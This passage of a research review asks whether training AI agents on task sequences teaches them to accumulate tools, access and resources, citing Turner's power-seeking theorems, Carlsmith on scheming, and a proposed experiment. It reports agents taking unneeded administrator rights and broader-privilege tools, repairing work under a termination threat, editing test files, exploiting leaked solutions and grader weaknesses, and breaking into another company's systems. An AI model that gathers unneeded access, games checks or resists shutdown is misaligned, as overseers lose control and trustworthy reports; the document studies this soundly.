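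Number guessing may understate how much an agent can leave behind. The first agent can pass on only information, and it has to find each number anyway, so even ordinary play reveals the repeated answers. In a workspace with files, one agent might leave a tested program and another might leave nothing. The same switch would work there and would test the effect of downstream credit much more directly than the success rates that Froger and colleagues reported.

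### Transfer to other kinds of work

Froger and colleagues also tested their models on MemoryArena, whose tasks depend on information from earlier sessions. Seq-RL improved progress in all four domains. In physics, it raised the share of tasks fully solved from 35% to 55%, while single-task RL lowered it to 25%. In travel planning, where every model does badly, Seq-RL raised the progress score from 3.1 to 10.3. The prompt contained the full text of the earlier sessions, so the agent had to find and apply information but didn't have to decide what to save. Froger and colleagues compared Seq-RL only with the original model and single-task RL. Since training after a saved history explains most of the accuracy gain on the main tests, it may also explain much of the gain on MemoryArena.

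Models can also learn to build reusable material without any reward from later tasks. In *MetaExp*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model, GLM-5.2, work through 1,000 families of five tasks. In some families, the tasks share a set of unfamiliar tools. In others, they share a procedure but use different names and data. After each task, GLM-5.2 received feedback and could create, revise or delete skill files for the next one. The sequences also included a few unrelated tasks, so that applying an old skill wouldn't always make sense. Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to imitate 4,956 of the resulting records, including both the work on the tasks and the changes to the skill files.

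The trained model started each new benchmark with no skill files and its weights fixed. After 40 practice tasks on spreadsheets, its success rate on 350 other spreadsheet tasks rose from 65.0% to 73.5%. Under the same procedure, the original model's rate fell from 68.9% to 66.7%. Part of the trained model's gain made up for its lower starting point, and it finished 4.6 points above the original model's score before practice. On AutomationBench, which involves business tasks across several applications, practice raised the trained model's success rate from 14.5% to 29.3%, about twice the original model's gain.

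This is better evidence of transfer than the new games in LatentGym, because the model built its skill files from scratch in unfamiliar kinds of work. The result also held when Li and colleagues removed software, finance and web services from the training data, with the spreadsheet score rising from 62.7% to 72.0%. The trained model kept fewer skills than the original and used them far more often. It was also better at using expert-written skills, scoring 41.4% on a separate benchmark compared with 33.3% for the original. Its gains therefore again come from both better files and better use of them.

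The habit didn't help on investment-banking tasks, where the trained model's success rate fell by 2.5 points after practice, while the original model's rose by 3.7. Li and colleagues found that some of the trained model's skills came from particular cases and interfered with otherwise correct solutions. As in SkillRise and Connect the Dots, the system gave the model a place to store skill files and asked it to reflect after every task, so the model didn't decide for itself to start keeping them.

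## Does learned tool-building become a general strategy of accumulating means?

Training on task sequences can make models better at writing scripts and notes, and at using the ones they find. These are modest skills. The old argument about instrumental subgoals suggests that they could grow into something broader, in four steps:

1. Training credits work on early tasks with some of the reward from later ones, so it rewards the model for building things that help later.
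2. The later tasks vary and the model can't foresee them, so means that serve many ends earn more than means that serve one. A function that can search any set of records is worth more than one that finds Swedish contacts.
3. The habit generalises. The model starts gathering useful means in workspaces unlike those it trained in, even where nobody rewards it for doing so.
4. The habit extends from scripts to other things that help with many tasks, such as passwords, permissions, storage and computing time.

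A more ordinary reading is that models learn engineering habits tied to familiar kinds of work, such as fetching every record, keeping a script that was hard to debug, and reading old notes before starting. Many office workers have the same habits without any interest in power.

Both readings predict better scripts, so telling them apart requires looking at what else the model does. A model that has learned to prepare for whatever comes next could apply that habit to an administrator's password, while one that has learned to save scripts for searching contacts could not. The published training environments gave models no practice at gathering access before they needed it. On Seq-RL's simulated phone the agent can already use every app, and in AppWorld it can look up the user's passwords when a task calls for them. The habit could therefore spread to access only through what the model already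 knows about passwords and permissions. Language models know a great deal about both, but their developers also train them to respect permissions, which makes this spread less likely.

### Five tests

Five questions would help to separate the two readings.

- Does the model build things that the current task doesn't need?
- Given a choice, does it prefer general means to ones that suit the current task slightly better?
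- Does it do this in environments unlike those it trained in?
- Does it gather access as well as code?
- Does it continue when gathering costs more than it returns, or when the rules forbid it?

A good engineer might build tools before they are needed, prefer general ones, and do the same in a new job. Good engineering would be a much weaker explanation if a model collected access that no task required, or kept collecting after being instructed to stop. The table scores the main training studies and AllocBench on each question.

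| Study | Unneeded building | General means | New environments | Access | Costly or forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Prompt asks for functions | Prompt asks for them | Yes, unfamiliar apps | Not tested | Not tested |
| SMITH | Prompt requires a tool | Yes, but rewarded directly | Yes, new problem families | Not tested | Not tested |
| SkillRise | Prompt asks for a document | Prompt asks for general terms | Only new tasks of the same kinds | Not tested | Not tested |
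| Connect the Dots | Prompt asks for hints | Not tested | New games improved, not always through hints | Not tested | Not tested |
| Seq-RL, Froger and colleagues | Unclear | Not tested | Better at software repair; tool-building not measured | Not tested | Not tested |
| AllocBench, Wang and Xu | Can't tell, since each problem needs a script | Not tested | Learned waiting didn't carry over to scripts | Not tested | Haiku 4.5 kept building at a loss |

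Seq-RL comes closest to showing unneeded building, because the trained model used Python far more often even on separate tasks. It also wrote more than the model that Froger and colleagues trained on separate tasks, with 6,700 output tokens per Search task compared with 5,250, and 5,410 per Execution task compared with 4,800. The extra work made no clear difference to success, which was 0.7 points higher on Search and 1.4 points lower on Execution, both within statistical uncertainty. A habit of preparing for later tasks would look roughly like this when there are none, but so would a habit of double-checking. The original model, which had no sequence training, wrote more than either trained model.

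### Why general means pay

The best-known formal treatment of the subject supports the idea that varied goals favour general means. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average over many possible reward functions:

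POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*<sub>R</sub>(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R* is a reward function, *V*<sub>R</sub>(*s*) is the largest total reward an agent could collect from state *s* under *R*, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction in front puts the result on a per-step scale. The formula subtracts the reward for the starting state because the agent has no control over it.

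Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a single state can expect 0.5 per step, so that state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there will pick the better of the two, which averages 2/3. With three such states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

The main theorems compare actions that lead to different sets of options. Suppose going right gives the agent a copy of every option it would have by going left, plus others. For any reward function that makes left better, swapping the rewards between matching states gives another that makes right better. Across all the ways of rearranging the rewards, right is therefore better at least as often as left. In this sense most goals favour keeping options open. In many environments they also favour avoiding shutdown, because an agent that has been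 shut down has no further options.

Task sequences fit this definition quite closely. The later tasks are a sample of different goals, and the reward an agent can expect on them from a given workspace is a kind of average over those goals. Downstream credit therefore rewards the agent for a limited form of power, the ability to do well on whatever tasks the training set might supply next. Seeing this incentive doesn't require a theorem about most possible reward functions.

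The theorem doesn't show that a trained network will seek power. Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies in finite problems where the agent can see the whole state, and they acknowledge that learned policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal. When they refer to "most" reward functions, they also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although developers choose rewards with some care. They give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the result to many decision-makers that aren't optimal, if changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the 2019 theorem doesn't establish that agents would pursue their goals in catastrophic ways.

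The theory shows that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' power can differ by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A script that the agent can write whenever it needs one is close to this case, though writing a real script takes more than one step. A credential that someone offers once and then withdraws is different, because the agent can't go back for it. The theory therefore gives a far stronger reason to collect scarce, one-time access than to collect scripts, but the published training environments contain almost no such access.

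### A rewarded sequence is one long episode

If a model writes a script on the first task to use on the fourth, whether it cares about something beyond its training episode depends on what counts as an episode. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines the episode as the span of time over which training directly pushes the model to care about the consequences of its actions. Carlsmith worries mainly about goals that extend past that span, because a model with such goals might behave well during training to gain power afterwards.

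Under that definition, six tasks with downstream credit are a single episode. A model can invest in tools during that episode without having a goal that extends beyond it, so tool-building inside a rewarded sequence is not in itself a sign of scheming. It would be more informative if the model kept investing when it knew the sequence was over, though even that could be a habit carried over from the rewarded tasks.

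Training can also create incentives over a longer span than its designers intended. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a small learner that plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self, cooperating or defecting at each step. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is an investment that returns twice what the learner gives up. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, and always defecting earns −0.5. The learning algorithm counted only the current reward, which should have taught the learner to defect, and under ordinary training the learner did defect.

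The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards stayed the same and each learner still optimized only its immediate reward, but the learners now often cooperated. Those that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefits when the learners were compared, so the training kept and copied them.

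To remove the effect, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next one to arrive. This reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in most settings, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The same remedy failed in a simulated news recommender. Resetting a workspace works similarly, but it destroys the investment instead of passing it to another learner.

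Developers of language models also compare versions and keep the best. If a company trained models with single-task RL but kept the version that did best in long coding sessions, that choice could favour models that prepare for later tasks, even though the training reward did not. Choosing among a handful of versions is much weaker selection than population-based training, so the effect may be tiny.

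In another experiment, without selection among learners, a standard algorithm called Q-learning kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, although it too counted only the present reward. A learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation tends to coincide with a good reward that the previous step produced. The algorithm credits that reward to the current action.

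The same confusion could arise in the version of Seq-RL without downstream credit. An agent that inherits a good tool already gets credit on the second task for an advantage created on the first. If it also tends to build another tool during the second task, building would earn some reward by association. This could be one reason removing downstream credit made so little difference. But the learner in this experiment was far simpler than a language model, and nobody has measured whether the effect is appreciable in language models.

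### What agents do when access is on offer

The training studies never gave their agents more access than their tasks required, but several evaluations of released models did. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux machine and gave them ten maintenance tasks in a row. The machine and the conversation persisted throughout, and the agent could see the names of all the coming tasks, so it had some reason to prepare. A language model judged whether the agent had sought power in ways the task didn't require, such as by giving itself lasting administrator rights.

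The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks (1.8%), and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. Corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scored separately, unauthorized changes to the environment averaged 2.4%, acquiring resources 0.9%, and increasing the agent's own autonomy 0.3%.

Some of the flagged behaviour has little to do with accumulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro often treated the list of upcoming tasks as an instruction to start them, and guessed their content from their names. Opus 4.6 went back to repair earlier tasks when its pass rate fell below 70%, especially when the prompt included a threat to terminate it below that level. Azarm and colleagues count this as self-preservation, though the agent stated openly what it was doing, and most users would want failed work repaired. The repairs do show a model working to improve its overall result when the prompt bases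 its score on the whole sequence.

The low rates are mildly reassuring, but they could leave out the behaviour that matters most here. The researchers tuned the judge to overlook unneeded administrator commands if these were standard practice, and they checked only a sample of the tasks it had passed. Agents also overreached more often when they struggled. The rate was 8.7% on tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% on those that took five or fewer. The study doesn't compare models trained with and without task sequences, so it can't show whether such training raises the rate.

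Agents overreach far more often when the broader option is simply another tool on the list. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 544 scenarios, each with a single task and six tools that could each complete it. Three of the tools had narrow permissions and three had broader ones. For a calendar query, for instance, one tool might read only the calendar while another could also open emails and files. The narrow tools sometimes failed with a temporary error. Six of the models used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones more than 30% of the time. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

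Much of this looks like impatience to finish the current task. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 scenarios. In 13 others it switched to one after a single narrow tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. An agent accumulating means for future tasks should also especially favor authority that lasts, but only 3 of the 11 models had their highest rate in the benchmark's category for this, temporal persistence.

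Some of the rest seems to happen because agents don't know how much privilege each tool has. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) labelled each tool with its privilege level. The labels reduced premature use of broad tools in every model that had a measurable rate of it to begin with, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. An agent that wanted authority for its own sake could have used the labels to find tools with more privilege.

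*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six models without a task for ten cycles, three times each, with persistent memory and a prompt telling them to do what they wanted. In 7 of the 18 runs, including every run of GPT-5 and o3, the agent set itself a project and worked on it over several cycles. One agent built a system for organizing its own knowledge. So some models will build things that no task requires, at least when a prompt encourages them to explore. However, the agents could only save notes and message the operator, so they had no way to gain more access.

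### Whether reinforcement learning raises the tendency

If rewarding tool-building led models to accumulate means in general, we would expect reinforcement learning as a whole to push models somewhat in that direction. The most direct measurements use InstrumentalEval, a benchmark released in 2025. It has 76 written scenarios that test for behaviour such as a model avoiding shutdown, breaking into computers, copying itself or deceiving people. A judge model scores each response from 0 to 1, and the benchmark reports the share of responses that score at least 0.5.

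Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, applied it to versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think that its developers had published from successive points in its training. The model first imitated examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through RL with automatically checked answers.

| Stage of training | Responses scored as instrumental |
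|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs | 38.2% |
| RL, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of RL | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as an early rise followed by a long decline. The decline is clear, but most of the rise happened before RL began. After that, the rate rose by six scenarios out of 76 to its peak, and the neighbouring versions scored 34.2% and 38.2%, so the peak could easily be noise. The two judge models also agreed on only 55% of responses at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. In a preliminary test of a larger version of the model, the rate was again lower after RL (22.4%) than after imitation (35.5%).

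Part of the decline could come from the test itself, which cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. If later versions reasoned longer before answering, as models often do after this kind of RL, more of their responses might have ended before reaching anything the judge would flag. The paper doesn't report response lengths.

Critics object more broadly that such scores depend heavily on wording. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) added a short sentence to the end of each InstrumentalEval prompt. Qwen3-30B Instruct scored 81.7% with a sentence encouraging instrumental behaviour and 2.8% with one discouraging it, so the score reflects the prompt as much as the model. This is also somewhat reassuring, because a tendency that one sentence can suppress is easier to manage than one that persists despite instructions. Writing about taking over a server is also very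 different from doing it, and a written scenario gives the model nothing to carry into a later task.

Reinforcement learning did increase models' pursuit of a high score in other measurements. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents that changed their beliefs about what a grader would reward. They then tested the models where the grader's preference conflicted with what users or developers wanted, and counted how often the models followed the grader's preference. The models did so more often as reinforcement learning went on. Training that taught the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flawed rewards raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33% to 86%.

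A model that aims for a high score could behave like one that aims for resources. If it predicts that spare access will earn reward, it would have a reason to collect it, but it would lose that reason if it predicted a penalty. This behaviour might be easier to correct than a general habit of collecting resources, as long as the model couldn't detect when nobody was checking.

A comparison of two related models is consistent with the findings of Højmark and colleagues. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents got credit by exploiting weaknesses in the grading instead of doing the intended work. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 0.6% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from the same base model mainly through RL, did so in 13.9%. Their training after the base model differed, so RL may not explain the whole gap. Together with the OLMo results, the comparison suggests that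 the effect of RL depends on exactly what the training rewards. None of these studies rewarded agents' work on one task based on success on another.

### Shortcuts that outlast a task

An agent can also accumulate knowledge of a weakness, which helps with every later task that shares it. This happened in a misconfigured pilot run of Froger and colleagues' software-repair benchmark. Agents working through a sequence of tasks found reference solutions during the early ones and reached 100% success by the third. This never happened in separate runs. Froger and colleagues removed the Git history from the benchmark after the pilot.

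Froger and colleagues' explanation is that each reset erased what the agent had discovered. That explains why agents in separate runs couldn't keep using the solutions. It doesn't fully explain why none of those agents found them, since an agent in a sequence also had to make the discovery during one of its tasks. The discovery may have required knowledge built up over two tasks, or the pilot may have been small. The paper doesn't give the number of runs.

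The pilot involved no training, so a persistent workspace can have this effect without the model learning a habit of accumulation. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues more generally that skills and beliefs an agent stores during use can change how it behaves even if its weights stay the same. Persistence also changed other behaviour. In the main experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro edited existing test files 542 times in sequences and 56 times in separate runs. Froger and colleagues think it was adjusting the tests to fit its own broad changes to the code.

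The Reward Hacking Benchmark reports exploitation rates for separate tasks and for chains of tasks. On separate tasks, the rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was low in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four tasks, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five, and then levelled off.

The tasks change in content as the chains get longer, so the jump in cheating isn't clear evidence that agents learn to cheat as a sequence goes on. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against information the agent can't see, so an honest agent can no longer confirm its own answer. Thaman attributes the jump to this. The 8.1% is also only about five chains, since each of the 13 models attempted five chains of each length. And unlike the pilot, the chains don't compare the same tasks with and without a reset, because each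 step needs the output of the one before.

Exploitation depended on both opportunity and difficulty. When Thaman tightened the environment, the exploitation rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no loss of task success. On harder versions of the tasks, the rate rose for every model, including the two that had never exploited anything. As with the struggling agents in *SysAdmin*, a shortage of honest ways to finish the task seems to explain this better than a desire to accumulate means.

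In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigation found that OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies trains the same model on the same tasks with and without downstream credit, and then compares the two versions in a new environment that offers access they don't need.

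The training could follow Seq-RL with three changes. Later tasks should count for more than 0.15 of the return, because the signal may otherwise be too weak to learn from. Some sequences should contain no recurring tasks, so that building a tool every time isn't the best policy. A third version of the model should receive downstream credit taken from a different attempt at the same sequence. Its rewards would vary as much as the real ones but would not depend on what the agent had built. Comparing the versions would show whether any difference comes from the link between building and later success or only from a noisier reward.

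Each version would need several training runs. A single Seq-RL run took Froger and colleagues about 25,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, so a smaller model would be more practical. It should also be possible to run the test before and after the usual safety training. Otherwise, if the model left the extra access alone, nobody would know whether it had never acquired the habit or had separately learned to respect permissions.

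For the test, the agent might work through ten tasks in a simulated company unlike anything in training. Its starting permissions would be enough for every task, but it could acquire an administrator role, a credential that lasts for months, extra storage or more computing time. The researchers would also make useless items available, such as access to an empty archive, to see whether the agent collects things indiscriminately. They would count what it acquired before any task required it, along with the scripts it wrote.

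They would then vary the instructions, telling some agents that many more tasks were coming and others that the workspace would be deleted after the current one. For some agents, each acquisition would use up steps they needed for the task. Others would have an explicit rule against acquiring more access than the task required.

If downstream credit led to more scripts but no more access, the model would have learned an engineering habit. If it led to more of both, but only when the agent expected further tasks, the model would have learned a fairly general way of planning for later work, which might be acceptable as long as it obeyed the rule. Collecting access just before the workspace was deleted would suggest a habit that persisted even when it was no longer useful. The strongest support for the original worry would be a model that collected access despite the cost and the rule, and did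 so more often than the version without downstream credit.

The difference might be hard to detect. If an unneeded acquisition occurred in 2% of sessions without downstream credit and 4% of sessions with it, researchers would need about 1,140 independent sessions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. *SysAdmin* ran 40 sessions per model.
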